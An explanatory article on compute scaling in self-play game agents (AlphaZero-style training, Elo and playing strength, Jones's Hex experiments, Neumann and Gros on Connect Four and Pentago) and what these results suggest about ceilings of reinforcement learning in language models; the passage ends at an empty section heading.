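# What the compute curves of self-play game agents say about the limits of reinforcement learning in language models

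## Self-play, playing strength and three kinds of ceiling

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding its attempts according to how well they went and making rewarded behaviour more likely. Its best-known successes came from board games. In March 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then one of the world's strongest professionals, four games to one. Its successors became stronger through self-play alone, learning from games against copies or earlier versions of themselves. Developers of large language models now use reinforcement learning too, mostly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

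Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that a language model's share of correct answers follows an S-shaped curve as training compute grows, so the gains eventually flatten. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argued in November 2025 that this kind of training was close to its effective limit, but his argument was about cost, since each further step up would multiply the bill. A flat curve may mean that there is nothing more to learn from the problems, or only that one model or method has reached its limit, and the curve alone does not show which.

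People often judge the limits of reinforcement learning in language models by looking at games, where researchers can sometimes measure an agent against perfect play. Ord takes one estimate of the trade-off between training and thinking time from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), a study of the game Hex. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the hope that reinforcement learning would lead language models to new ways of reasoning came partly from Go. But a game program's rating and a language model's score measure different things, and the two kinds of program learn in different ways.

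### The AlphaZero loop

Go has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so the full game tree has roughly 10^360 nodes (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*), too many for any computer to search. AlphaGo searched a small part of the tree, using neural networks to suggest promising moves and evaluate the resulting positions. Its developers first trained it to imitate about 30 million moves by strong human players. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, was trained without human games. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go, and most of the game curves that follow come from agents that use AlphaZero's method.

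*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that takes a position and returns a probability for every move, p, and an estimate of the result, v, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training starts from random parameters, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which consists of many short simulations. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, the engineer Eric Jang breaks a simulation into selection, expansion, evaluation and backup. Starting from the current position, the search repeatedly selects the move with the highest value of

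Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result the search has found for that move so far, P is the network's probability for it, N counts the visits to the position, n counts the visits to the move, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has neglected, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. When the path reaches a position outside the tree, the search adds it and takes the network's estimate v in place of playing the game out. It then carries that estimate back along the path, updating every average and switching the point of view between the players at each step.

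After a few hundred or a few thousand simulations, the visit counts form a new set of move probabilities, π. Suppose the network gave move A 60% and move B 10%, but most lines beginning with A led to positions with low estimated values. Later simulations would mostly explore other moves, and B might finish with 70% of the visits. The program picks its move from π and repeats the process for each side in turn until the game ends with a result, z, determined by the rules.

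The network then learns from every position in the game. Gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters θ in small steps, lowers the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

(the c here is a different constant). The first term moves the estimated result towards the actual one. The second moves the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, so that next time B has a better probability before the search begins. The last penalizes large parameters. The updated network then plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

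The network learns to imitate the moves the search favored at each position, regardless of who won, so the losing side's moves are also training targets. The game's result enters training through the value estimate, v. Search turns the network into a stronger player, and the network then learns from that player's games, a process Jones calls amplification.

Jang calls the search a heuristic that works in practice. It isn't guaranteed to improve on the network, and it can fail if there are too few simulations or the estimates v are bad. Early in training, the estimates are bad for almost all positions. The network first learns to judge positions near the end of a game, where the winner is clear, and the search gradually extends that knowledge to earlier positions.

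### Elo and playing strength

A game has no score that measures skill on its own, since the result depends on the opponent. Researchers therefore use Elo ratings, which come from human chess. If players i and j have ratings r_i and r_j, the expected score of i is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

with a win counting 1 and a draw one half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 10/11, or about 0.91.

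The same prediction has a simpler form. Give each player a positive number g, the playing strength, and let

E = g_i / (g_i + g_j)

so that the ratio of two strengths gives the odds. The two formulas agree if r = 400 · log10(g), because 10^((r_j − r_i)/400) is then just g_j/g_i. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, use this identity to explain a pattern that earlier work had reported without naming it. Studies of game agents often show Elo as a straight line against the logarithm of compute. If r rises by s points for every tenfold increase in compute C, then log10(g) rises by s/400, and so

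g ∝ C^(s/400)

which is a power law, the form that researchers had already found for the prediction error of language models in pretraining.

With a hypothetical slope of 200 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, an agent's strength grows as compute to the power 1/2. An agent with a hundred times its opponent's compute is ten times as strong and should score about 0.91. With ten thousand times the compute, it is a hundred times as strong and should score 0.99. Each hundredfold increase multiplies its strength by ten and adds 400 Elo points, but the second adds only 0.08 to its score against that opponent. On a chart of score against log compute, the agent would seem to have stalled. A bounded score can flatten while the underlying quantity keeps growing at the same rate. This matters for any comparison with language models, which usually have only bounded scores.

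Elo has two limits. The first is that ratings are relative. Adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction, so a rating means nothing without a reference point. Jones sets perfect play at zero, which was possible because an existing Hex program played perfectly on the boards in the study. The second is that Elo assumes transitivity, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this assumption. If one player always chose rock, another paper and a third scissors, all three would earn the same rating, and Elo would predict an even contest between any two of them, although the winner of every pairing is certain. Self-play training could in principle produce a similar cycle, with each version beating the last but none getting better in general.

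### The language-model side

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, most of it written by people. The resulting base model can produce some correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems before any reinforcement learning. Ord describes pretraining as imitation learning. In that respect a language model resembles the original AlphaGo, which copied human moves before it learned from its own games, and differs from AlphaZero, which had no imitation stage.

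Verifiable-reward RL starts from the base model, or from one trained further on worked solutions. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and an automatic checker returns 1 if the answer matches the known one, or if a program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. In the common version of the method, which *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) summarises, the model samples a group of answers to the same problem. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method doesn't use tree search to produce training targets, and it has no opponent that improves alongside the model, so the problems don't get harder as the model improves.

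The usual measure of progress is the pass rate, the share of sampled answers that are correct. Khatri and colleagues estimate it from 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems kept out of training. Unlike Elo, the pass rate needs no opponent, but it still depends on the choice of problems. The same model might score 0.9 on a school test and 0.1 on an olympiad. The pass rate also cannot exceed 1, so a rising curve must eventually flatten.

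Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If R is the chance that a single attempt at a given problem succeeds, then

pass@N = the average over problems of 1 − (1 − R)^N

and with N = 1 this is the pass rate again. Two models with the same pass rate can differ widely at larger N. Suppose one solves half the problems every time and the other half never, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass rate of 0.5. Over ten attempts the first model stays at 0.5 and the other reaches 0.999. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, use the measure in a dispute that is still open: whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve, or mostly makes it more likely to use reasoning that the base model could already produce. As evidence of ability, pass@N has weaknesses that Yue and colleagues acknowledge.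 A model can reach a correct number through faulty reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. With an astronomically large N even random typing would hit on a solution. The measure tells most at values of N that someone could afford to run, and where a lucky guess is unlikely, as with a program that has to pass many tests.

### Compute, single runs and the frontier

Training compute is the arithmetic used to make the system, including generating the games or answers it learns from. For AlphaZero, generating games takes nearly all of the compute, because choosing one move requires many passes through the network. Neumann and Gros calculate it by multiplying the number of learning steps, the new positions needed for each step, the simulations per move and the compute for one pass. They leave out the compute for the learning itself, which they treat as negligible. For language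 models, the corresponding compute is used to write out long solutions, most of which may be wrong.

Test-time compute is the compute a finished system uses when it runs. In a game, it depends on the size of the tree search before each move, which can differ from the size used in training. A language model uses it for longer reasoning or repeated attempts. Developers pay for training once and for test-time compute at every use, and Ord's argument depends largely on that difference. Training and test-time compute are more closely related in AlphaZero than this difference in cost suggests, because the network is trained to predict what a search would have found. As Jang describes it, the network absorbs a thousand simulations' worth of search, and the next thousand can start from there.

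A training curve should also be labeled as either a single run or a compute frontier. A single run follows one network, and in Jones's data its performance traces a rough S-shape, from random play up to a plateau. The compute frontier, which Neumann and Gros call the Pareto front, is the best performance that any model in a family reaches at each level of training compute. A small network can lead at low compute because each of its games takes less compute, so it plays more of them. As it levels off, a larger network overtakes it, then a larger one still. The frontier can therefore keep rising in a straight line while every run beneath it flattens. Comparing one language model's training curve with a game frontier will make the language model look worse than it should.

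### Three ceilings

The task ceiling is the best result the task allows. In a game this is perfect play, which does not always win. Chess, for example, is probably a draw when both sides play perfectly. Where a solver exists, researchers can measure how far an agent falls short of perfect play. On a set of problems, the task ceiling is a pass rate of 1, or slightly less if the answer key has mistakes. Once a model reaches it, the test cannot measure further improvement, and the score is only weak evidence of how the model would do on harder problems.

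The model ceiling is the level at which a network of fixed size and design stops improving with more training. A larger or better-designed network would go higher. Khatri and colleagues report the same effect of size in language models, where the larger of their two models levels off at a higher pass rate.

The recipe ceiling is the level at which one training method stops improving a model that another method would improve further. Khatri and colleagues write that "RL Performance Ceilings are Not Universal": some choices, such as the loss function (the quantity that training minimises), change the level at which the curve flattens, while others mainly change how fast it gets there. Slides from the ICLR machine-learning conference, which draw on the same research and so add no separate evidence, include the warning "Cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer!" Games have recipe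 ceilings too. Jang gives the example of self-play agents that resign as soon as they fall behind. Finished endgames disappear from the training data, the network gets worse at evaluating them, and the search begins to recommend worse moves than the network would have made alone. A larger network would not fix this, but making the agents play a tenth of their games to the end might.

All three kinds of ceiling look alike on a chart. A solver can show whether an agent has reached the task ceiling, and a larger network trained in the same way can show whether size was the obstacle. The recipe is harder to rule out, because nobody can try every method, and a plateau that looks like a model ceiling today may turn out to be a recipe ceiling when someone finds a better loss function. Fitting a curve does not solve this problem. Khatri and colleagues summarise each run by an asymptote A, the pass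 rate that the fitted curve approaches as training compute grows without limit. But the formula holds the model and the training data fixed, so A describes that combination under that recipe. For game agents, the amount of search must also stay fixed, since a network that has stopped learning can still play better when it searches longer.

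## Hex: training compute, search compute and board size

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells. Each player owns one pair of opposite sides, and the first to connect their two sides with an unbroken chain of stones wins. The game cannot end in a draw, and Black, who moves first, wins with perfect play. According to Jones, computers overtook people on large Hex boards only in 2020, four years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

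Jones chose Hex mainly because the board can be any size, so the game can be made harder in even steps without changing the rules. The rules are also simple enough to run many thousands of games at once on a graphics processor. Chess and shogi have special rules, such as castling, that make fast code much harder to get right. Hex also has a program, MoHex, that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

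### Training and rating the agents

Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer of a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones capped the network size separately for each board, and on 3×3 the largest network had four layers of two neurons. Training compute varied with the network's depth and width and the length of the run. Most other settings stayed the same, including the tree search, which used 64 nodes (positions in the tree) for every move. Each run used one consumer graphics card, and all the training took about 500 card-hours. The fastest 9×9 agent came within 50 Elo points of perfect play after about three hours of training.

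Jones saved about 2,800 snapshots of the networks as they trained, at intervals that grew longer as each run went on. Snapshots for the same board size then played each other, 1,024 games per pair, for a total of about 700 million games. Moving first is a large advantage in Hex, which people usually cancel with the "pie rule", which lets the second player swap sides after seeing the first move. Jones instead had each snapshot play half its games as Black and half as White.

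To anchor the ratings, Jones had the best agents play 128 games each against MoHex, and they came out about even. Perfect play is rated zero, so a weaker agent's rating is a negative number that measures how far it is from perfect.

Agents that score "about even" can still make some mistakes. *Evaluation beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) reused four of Jones's strongest 9×9 agents to study what they had learned. Three of them won 92% of their games as Black against MoHex, and the other won 77%. A perfect Black would have won every game. Any agent must lose as White if its opponent plays perfectly, so a 92% record as Black means an overall score of 0.46, or 27 Elo points below perfect play. The 77% record means 81 points below. Jones could hardly have detected the smaller gap, because a 90% interval from 128 games extends about seven percentage points either side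 of the measured score. Both gaps are small compared with that of random play, which on 9×9 is almost 1,900 points below perfect. In the results that follow, "perfect play" means play within a few dozen points of perfect.

### Single runs and the frontier

On a logarithmic scale of compute, the frontier has much the same S-shape as the individual runs beneath it. It is flat at random play, rises in a nearly straight line, and flattens again at zero.

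A run that plateaus at −800 Elo has reached the limit of its model. The frontier plateaus at zero because zero is perfect play, which no model can exceed.

Jones fitted the frontiers of all seven boards with one formula, called a change-point model because it consists of straight segments that meet at corners. Let b be the length of the board's side and C the training compute, in arithmetic operations. With the coefficients that Jones reports, the model has two lines:

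plateau = −270 · b + 570

incline = 510 · log10(C) − 430 · b − 4400

The predicted rating follows the incline but cannot fall below the plateau, which is random play, or rise above zero. The model has only five fitted numbers for seven boards. One of them, 510, is the same for every board, so on the incline a tenfold increase in compute always adds about 500 Elo points. Making the board one step larger lowers the incline by 430 points, and an agent needs 10^(430/510), or about seven times, the compute to make up that loss.

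The formula gives these values for four of the boards:

| Board | Rating of random play | Compute at which play starts to improve | Compute for perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −240 | 5 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| 5×5 | −780 | 2 × 10^11 | 7 × 10^12 |
| 7×7 | −1,320 | 9 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^14 |
| 9×9 | −1,860 | 4 × 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^16 |

On a 3×3 board, an agent goes from random to perfect play with about a threefold increase in compute. On a 9×9 board, this takes more than a 4,000-fold increase. Larger boards slightly raise the compute an agent needs to start learning and greatly raise the compute it needs for the last stages.

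Two figures in Jones's text disagree with these coefficients. Jones writes that with each step up in board size, the compute needed to improve on random play grows fourfold and the gap between random and perfect play grows by 500 Elo points. The coefficients give about twofold and 270 points. The figures in the text can't all be right. If the gap grew by 500 points per step and a tenfold increase in compute added 500 points, the ratio of the compute needed for perfect play to the compute needed to improve on random play would grow tenfold per step. But the compute for perfect play grows only sevenfold, so the compute needed to improve on random play would have to fall as boards get larger, whereas Jones says it rises. The coefficients are consistent with one another, and the sevenfold figure for perfect play does follow from them.

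The formula also shows how much the choice of measure matters. On 9×9, it predicts ratings of −1,130 Elo for an agent trained with 10^14 operations, −620 for 10^15 and −110 for 10^16, so each tenfold increase in training compute adds 510 Elo. Against a perfect player, the same three agents would score about 0.15%, 3% and 35%, where the highest possible score is 50%. Someone who tracked only the results against MoHex would think that training had achieved almost nothing for two orders of magnitude and then suddenly started working.

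### Predicting large boards from small ones

Researchers often use small experiments to plan expensive ones. Jones tested whether this works when the problem grows as well as the network, by fitting the model to the smaller boards alone and comparing its predictions with the frontiers measured on the larger boards. The error, measured as unexplained variance, was small at first and fell exponentially as Jones added more boards to the fit.

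The fitted formula implies that perfect play on 6×6 takes about 1/300 of the compute needed on 9×9, so a researcher could largely work out how much compute the larger board needs before training on it. However, the test is a little easier than a true forecast. Jones settled on the change-point model after trying several other forms, so the larger boards test its coefficients more than its shape.

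Such a prediction works only if performance doesn't change abruptly between the small cases and the large one. Jones did not know in advance whether performance would rise smoothly. A sudden jump with more compute might have meant that an agent had found a key insight, and a jump at some board size might have meant that the insight exists only above a certain complexity. Jones found neither kind of jump, but allowed that this might be peculiar to Hex, whose rules are unusually simple.

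Agents can learn specific patterns while their ratings rise smoothly. Lovering and colleagues tested the snapshots on positions that they could win only by using a known pattern. The simplest is the bridge, in which a player's two stones have two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player connects the stones through the other. Agents passed more of these tests during training as their ratings rose. Many small discoveries, each worth a few points and made at different times, could add up to a smooth curve.

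Such a curve may not hold far beyond the data it was fitted to. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, studied a small language model learning to add four-digit numbers. Its results follow one trend up to about 415 training examples and a much steeper one after that. They could predict the steep part only when their data included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without random noise, they needed data from 415 examples, right at the bend. They conclude that if a sharp enough change lies far enough beyond the data, no existing method can predict what comes after it. The Hex frontiers have no such bend between 3×3 and 9×9, but this is only weak evidence about a 19×19 board.

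### Twice the compute, two wins in three

Jones summarizes the incline by saying that an agent needs about twice its opponent's compute to win two games out of three. The fitted slope implies a slightly higher win rate. Doubling the compute adds 510 × log10(2) = 154 Elo points, which gives an expected score of 0.71. A score of two thirds corresponds to 120 points per doubling, or exactly 400 for a tenfold increase.

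Playing strength grows as compute to the power s/400, where s is the slope. If an agent with twice the compute wins two games in three, the exponent is 1 and strength is proportional to compute. The fitted slope gives an exponent of about 1.28. After one doubling, the two exponents give similar win rates, 0.67 and 0.71, but with a hundred times the compute, the odds of winning are 100 to 1 with an exponent of 1 and about 350 to 1 with an exponent of 1.28.

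The rule applies only on the incline, because two agents that play perfectly will split their games even if one had far more compute.

Jones was interested in the figure of two thirds because a much simpler game produces it exactly. In this toy model, which Jones credits to Paul Christiano, each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of compute, and whoever holds the highest number wins. Suppose one player draws one number and the other draws two. Any of the three is equally likely to be the highest, and two of them belong to the second player, who therefore wins two times in three. In general, if the players draw m and n numbers, the first wins with probability

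m / (m + n)

which is the formula for playing strength, with the number of draws in place of the strength. The distribution that the numbers come from makes no difference, as long as both players use the same one and ties don't occur.

Jones suggests that Hex might work in a similar way. Each agent would have a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its compute, and the agent that picked the better strategy would win. If so, the outcome would depend on which agent had sampled more strategies, even though Hex seems to require deep understanding.

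The evidence for this is thin, and Jones says that for now the match can only count as serendipity. With an exponent of 1.28, each new unit of compute would have to add more strategies to the pool than the one before, and nothing in the model explains why that should happen. The model also has no equivalent of perfect play, since a player can always draw a higher number, and it does not explain why a larger board needs seven times the compute. The idea would be more convincing if the same exponent turned up in many games, but the exponents Neumann and Gros found in Connect Four and Pentago differ from the one for Hex.

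### Trading training for search

In all of these results, the agents searched 64 nodes before each move, both in training and in the rated games. Jones then took some of the snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and rated them again with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. With one node, the agent doesn't look ahead and chooses its move from the network's output alone. The networks did not change, so any difference in a snapshot's rating came from the search.

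More search helped considerably, but each snapshot's rating followed an S-shaped curve in search compute too, rising steeply in the middle and then levelling off. This is not an absolute limit, because a tree search with unlimited time could in principle work through every line of play, whatever network guided it. On a 9×9 board, though, that would take far more than 512 nodes. Returns to search diminish even without a network. *Hexbot Part 3* (2026), a programmer's account of building a Hex player, describes the strength of plain Monte Carlo tree search as growing with the logarithm of the number of simulated games.

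Jones next worked out which combinations of training and search gave the same rating. With both kinds of compute on logarithmic scales, these combinations fell along straight lines. For every tenfold increase in training compute, an agent could manage with about one fifteenth of the search compute and play equally well. Since log10(15) is about 1.18, the search compute S needed to hold a given rating follows

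S ∝ C^(−1.18)

An agent that searches 480 nodes per move would need 32 nodes with ten times the training and about 2 with a hundred times, if the network stayed the same size. A larger network uses more compute per node, so it would have to search even fewer nodes. Training beyond that point can save almost no more search, because a search needs at least one node. In the other direction, a tenfold increase in search replaces about a sevenfold increase in training. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites this result, among others, when it estimates that ten times more inference compute often has the same effect as three to ten times more pretraining for a language model.

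The trade surprised Jones, who had thought that search took much less compute than training. Caballero and colleagues put one search node at about 4.1 million operations for a Hex network with two layers of 128 neurons, so a 64-node search takes about 260 million. The fitted training compute for perfect play on 9×9 is 1.6 × 10^16 operations, about 60 million times as many. It seems odd that multiplying search compute by 15 should have the same effect as multiplying training compute by 10.

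Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move only in the current position, while training has to improve the network's moves across all the positions that could arise. This accounts for the difference in the absolute amounts of compute, but not for why the lines are straight or why the rate is 15, and Jones derives neither. Some trade-off was expected, since AlphaZero trains its network to predict the results of a search. But Jones measured the trade-off only on the 9×9 board and always trained with 64-node searches, so the rate might be different for agents trained with much smaller or larger searches.

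The best balance for a developer depends on how much the agent will play. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives a general rule for this. Let T be the training compute and I the total compute for every use of the finished system. Suppose that raising T by β orders of magnitude allows I to fall by α orders of magnitude with no loss of performance. At the cheapest combination, a small move along this line leaves the total T + I unchanged, so the extra cost of training exactly offsets the saving in use:

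β · T = α · I

Training should then use a fraction α/(α + β) of the total compute. For Hex, α = 1.18 and β = 1, so the fraction is 54%, and the plan that needs the least compute divides it nearly equally between training and all the games the agent will ever play. For the small network in the example above, 10^15 operations of training would be about right for an agent that will make three million moves with a 64-node search. An agent built for a single match should train less and search more per move.

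The rule holds only within the range where training and search compute can be traded for each other. Epoch AI reproduces estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) that put this range for Monte Carlo tree search at about 1.6 orders of magnitude, or fortyfold, for both training and search compute. The range shrinks abruptly to zero as an agent approaches perfect play, because search can't improve on a network that already picks the best move without looking ahead.

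### Extrapolating the search curve

Because a snapshot's gains from search level off, a straight line fitted to the middle of the curve would promise far too much from a larger search. Caballero and colleagues tried to predict the bend with a more flexible formula. Where a power law is a single straight line on logarithmic axes, theirs, which they call a broken neural scaling law, joins several such lines with smooth bends:

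y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(−c_i · f_i)

Here y is performance and x is the quantity that grows, such as compute. In the long run y approaches a, while b sets the height of the curve and c₀ is the slope of the first segment. The product has one factor for each bend, where d_i is the bend's location, c_i is the change in slope, and f_i is how gradual the bend is. With no bends, the formula reduces to an ordinary power law plus a constant.

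They applied the formula to one of Jones's snapshots, a network with two layers of 128 neurons. They fitted it to the network's ratings with smaller searches, and the extended curve accurately predicted the held-out ratings with larger ones. For this network, the results of small searches were enough to predict how its gains would tail off.

One successful curve is modest evidence. The formula has six constants even with a single bend, and Caballero and colleagues point out that it can fit any smooth curve given enough segments, so they judge it by points left out of the fit. Those points also lay within the range of 1 to 512 nodes that Jones had measured. Their result on addition applies here too. The method works when the data extend close to the bend, and it would not predict a second bend further out.

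### Beyond 9×9

People usually play Hex on boards of 11×11 or larger. Jones stopped at 9×9 because MoHex does not play perfectly on anything bigger. The fitted formula predicts that perfect play would take about 8 × 10^17 operations on 11×11 and 4 × 10^19 on 13×13. Developers could easily supply that much compute, but they would have no way to tell whether the agent was playing perfectly. If its rating stopped rising, it might have reached perfect play, or it might have reached the limits of its network or training method. Jones could distinguish these cases only because the boards were small enough for MoHex to play perfectly.

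The frontier was also measured with only one version of AlphaZero, one search size and nearly fixed settings. Better settings might move the incline to the left, so that every rating took less compute, or change its slope, but the study doesn't show which. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes Jones's work as one of the earliest examples of power-law scaling in reinforcement learning, and the nearest follow-up, by Neumann and Gros, used other games. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment in Hex itself, so the slope of 510, the sevenfold increase in compute for a larger board and the fifteenfold trade between training and search compute all come from a single set of runs.

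Playing strength is hard to measure without a perfect player or a range of opponents of intermediate strength. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested several Hex-playing programs on a 13×13 board against KataHex, a strong specialised engine. The programs scored 0% at both 100 and 1,600 simulations per move. In games among the programs themselves, the same increase in search raised one average score from 57% to 97%. More search clearly helped, but the scores against KataHex don't show by how much, or how much weaker the programs still were. Jones could measure gaps of more than a thousand points because hundreds of snapshots of intermediate strength lay between the weakest agents and MoHex.

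## Connect Four and Pentago: how strength grows with network size

In Hex, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, but the frontier alone does not show how to divide that compute between a larger network and longer training. Neumann and Gros measured the two effects separately in Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop discs into the seven columns of an upright board and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five on a six-by-six board, and they end each turn by rotating one quarter of the board. A player has at most seven possible moves in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago. Games last about 25 turns on average in Connect Four and 17 in Pentago. Solvers exist for both games, so Neumann and Gros could check how close their agents came to perfect play.

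### Networks trained to convergence

The agents used AlphaZero's method with small, fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer before. Neumann and Gros kept the number of layers fixed and varied the width of the hidden layers from 4 to 256 neurons, so the networks had from under a thousand to a few hundred thousand parameters. Every agent searched 300 positions per move, in training and in rated games. They trained each setup six times from different random seeds and left nearly all the other settings at the defaults of OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games and learning algorithms. The agents then played one another, in pools of 1,326 agents for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago.

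To find the model ceiling at each size, Neumann and Gros gave every network 10,000 training steps, by which point more training made little difference. The final ratings rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of parameters, N. In terms of playing strength g,

g ∝ N^0.88 in Connect Four

g ∝ N^0.87 in Pentago

A network with ten times the parameters therefore has a ceiling about 350 Elo points higher. If one converged Connect Four network is twice the size of another, the odds in favor of the larger one are 2^0.88, or 1.84 to 1, and it should score 0.65.

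The line flattened only for the largest networks. In Connect Four, these networks were within ten Elo points of a perfect solver. Neumann and Gros left them out of the fit because they had reached the task ceiling. The check in Pentago was slightly weaker because the reference player was only close to perfect. This player was their best trained agent with ten times the usual search, and it took its moves in the first half of the game from a four-terabyte database of perfect play.

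Ratings from a closed pool can mislead if all the agents share the same weaknesses. Neumann and Gros therefore rated the Connect Four networks again by playing them only against copies of the solver, with varying amounts of randomness in the copies' moves, from perfect play to random. They needed the weakened copies because the worst network was nearly 1,200 points below perfect play and would beat the full solver about once in a thousand games. The new ratings gave almost the same exponent.

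Prediction error did not follow the same law. Neumann and Gros tested the Connect Four networks on positions from random games, which the solver had labeled with the correct result and the best moves. The error in the estimated result hardly changed with network size. The move probabilities improved somewhat in larger networks but stayed far from the solver's, and those of the smallest networks were worse than assigning every legal move the same probability. In language-model pretraining, prediction error does follow a power law. It may be a poor guide to playing strength in Connect Four because random games contain many positions that competent players never reach.

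The exponents are less certain than the close match between the two games suggests. *Size Scaling in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) had reported exponents of 0.65 for Pentago and 0.35 for Connect Four, using shorter runs of 2,000 steps. A third hidden layer and 4,000 steps raised the Connect Four figure to 0.43. Neumann and Gros believed at the time that even the largest networks had converged, but the longer runs showed the exponent rising throughout training, though ever more slowly. Large networks take longer to reach their full strength, so a study that stops training too early will underestimate the benefit of size. Training length may not explain the whole change in Connect Four, because the two studies also differed in how many opening moves the agents chose with extra randomness during self-play.

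### The best size for a compute budget

Larger networks learned more from the same number of positions, but they used more compute to generate each one. Neumann and Gros plotted every agent's rating against its training compute C and found that the frontier was straight until it reached perfect play. In both games,

g ∝ C^0.55

so ten times the compute adds 220 Elo points. Doubling the compute gives odds of 1.46 to 1 and an expected score of 0.59. This is less than the 0.65 from doubling the parameters, because training the larger network to convergence takes more than twice the compute. The exponent hardly changed when Neumann and Gros averaged the six runs at each size instead of taking the best, so a developer who trains a single agent can expect similar returns.

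The two laws together show how the best network size N* should grow with compute. A converged network's strength is proportional to N^0.88, and the strength of the best agent at each budget is proportional to C^0.55. Suppose that a network on the frontier has always reached the same fraction of the strength it would have at convergence. Then

(N*)^0.88 ∝ C^0.55

N* ∝ C^(0.55/0.88) ≈ C^0.62

With ten times the compute, the best network is about 4.2 times larger. The compute for each position is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in these networks, so the remaining factor of 2.4 goes into generating more positions. The same arithmetic gives the following values for other budgets:

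| Increase in compute | Increase in best network size | Increase in positions | Expected score against the best agent at the old budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 0.59 |
| 10 times | 4.2 times | 2.4 times | 0.78 |
| 100 times | 18 times | 5.6 times | 0.93 |

The sizes of the agents on the frontier followed this rule in both games. Neumann and Gros fitted only the height of the line to those sizes and took its slope from the other two laws. But all the exponents came from the same experiments, so the match shows that they are consistent with each other without testing whether they would predict the best size for a much larger compute budget.

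Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tested such predictions in two single-player video games, the shooter Starpilot and the exploration game Craftax. They used a simpler learning method without tree search, and first worked out how the learning rate and batch size should change with compute. They then used runs of up to 10^17 operations to predict the best network size for 10^18 operations. The prediction was 31% too high in Starpilot and 3% too high in Craftax, but in both games the predicted network played almost as well as the best one. The best network size grew as compute to the power of 0.44 in one game and 0.43 in the other, or about 2.7 times for ten times the compute.

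Even a rule that predicts well overall can fail at a particular amount of compute. In Craftax, the larger of two networks was ahead at 10^14 operations, the smaller at 3 × 10^14, and the larger again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues suggest that agents in the middle of this range were giving up fighting enemies to learn to enter the dungeon, which earns more reward. Replacing one skill with another does not require extra capacity, and the smaller network could train on more of the game with the same compute.

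### Stopping before convergence

Agents in the Connect Four experiments kept improving well after they passed the frontier. A developer with a fixed compute budget should therefore stop training a network while it is still improving, because the compute used for its last improvements would achieve more in a larger network.

Suppose every network gains another 110 Elo points between its best stopping point and convergence. The frontier rises by the same 110 points when compute increases by a factor of 10^0.5, or about three. So with about three times the compute that a small network uses to reach its best stopping point, a larger network can match the small one's strength at convergence. With any more compute, a larger network is stronger however long the small one trains.

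Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, derived a more general version of this result from experiments on video games and a simple image-labeling task. They measured an agent's performance, I, as the least compute with which any network in the same family could match it. Their results fit the formula

I^(−β) = (N₀/N)^p + (E₀/E)^q

where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the game, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The left side shrinks as the agent improves, so it works as a measure of how much the agent still lacks. On the right, the term with N is the part due to limited size, and the term with E is the part due to limited training. If training compute is proportional to N × E, the best split for a given budget satisfies

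p · (N₀/N)^p = q · (E₀/E)^q

The two parts therefore stay in a fixed proportion at every budget, which is the assumption behind the Connect Four rule. The part due to size is q/(p + q) of the total, and this fraction is also the exponent for the best network size. If the formula holds for Connect Four, an exponent of 0.62 means that, at the best stopping point, limited size accounts for 62% of the total and unfinished training for the other 38%, which is the only part that training the same network longer can reduce.

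A long plateau at the end of a run may thus mean that the network was too small for the compute used to train it. Training a larger network would test this, if it trained long enough to overtake the smaller one.

### The estimate for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

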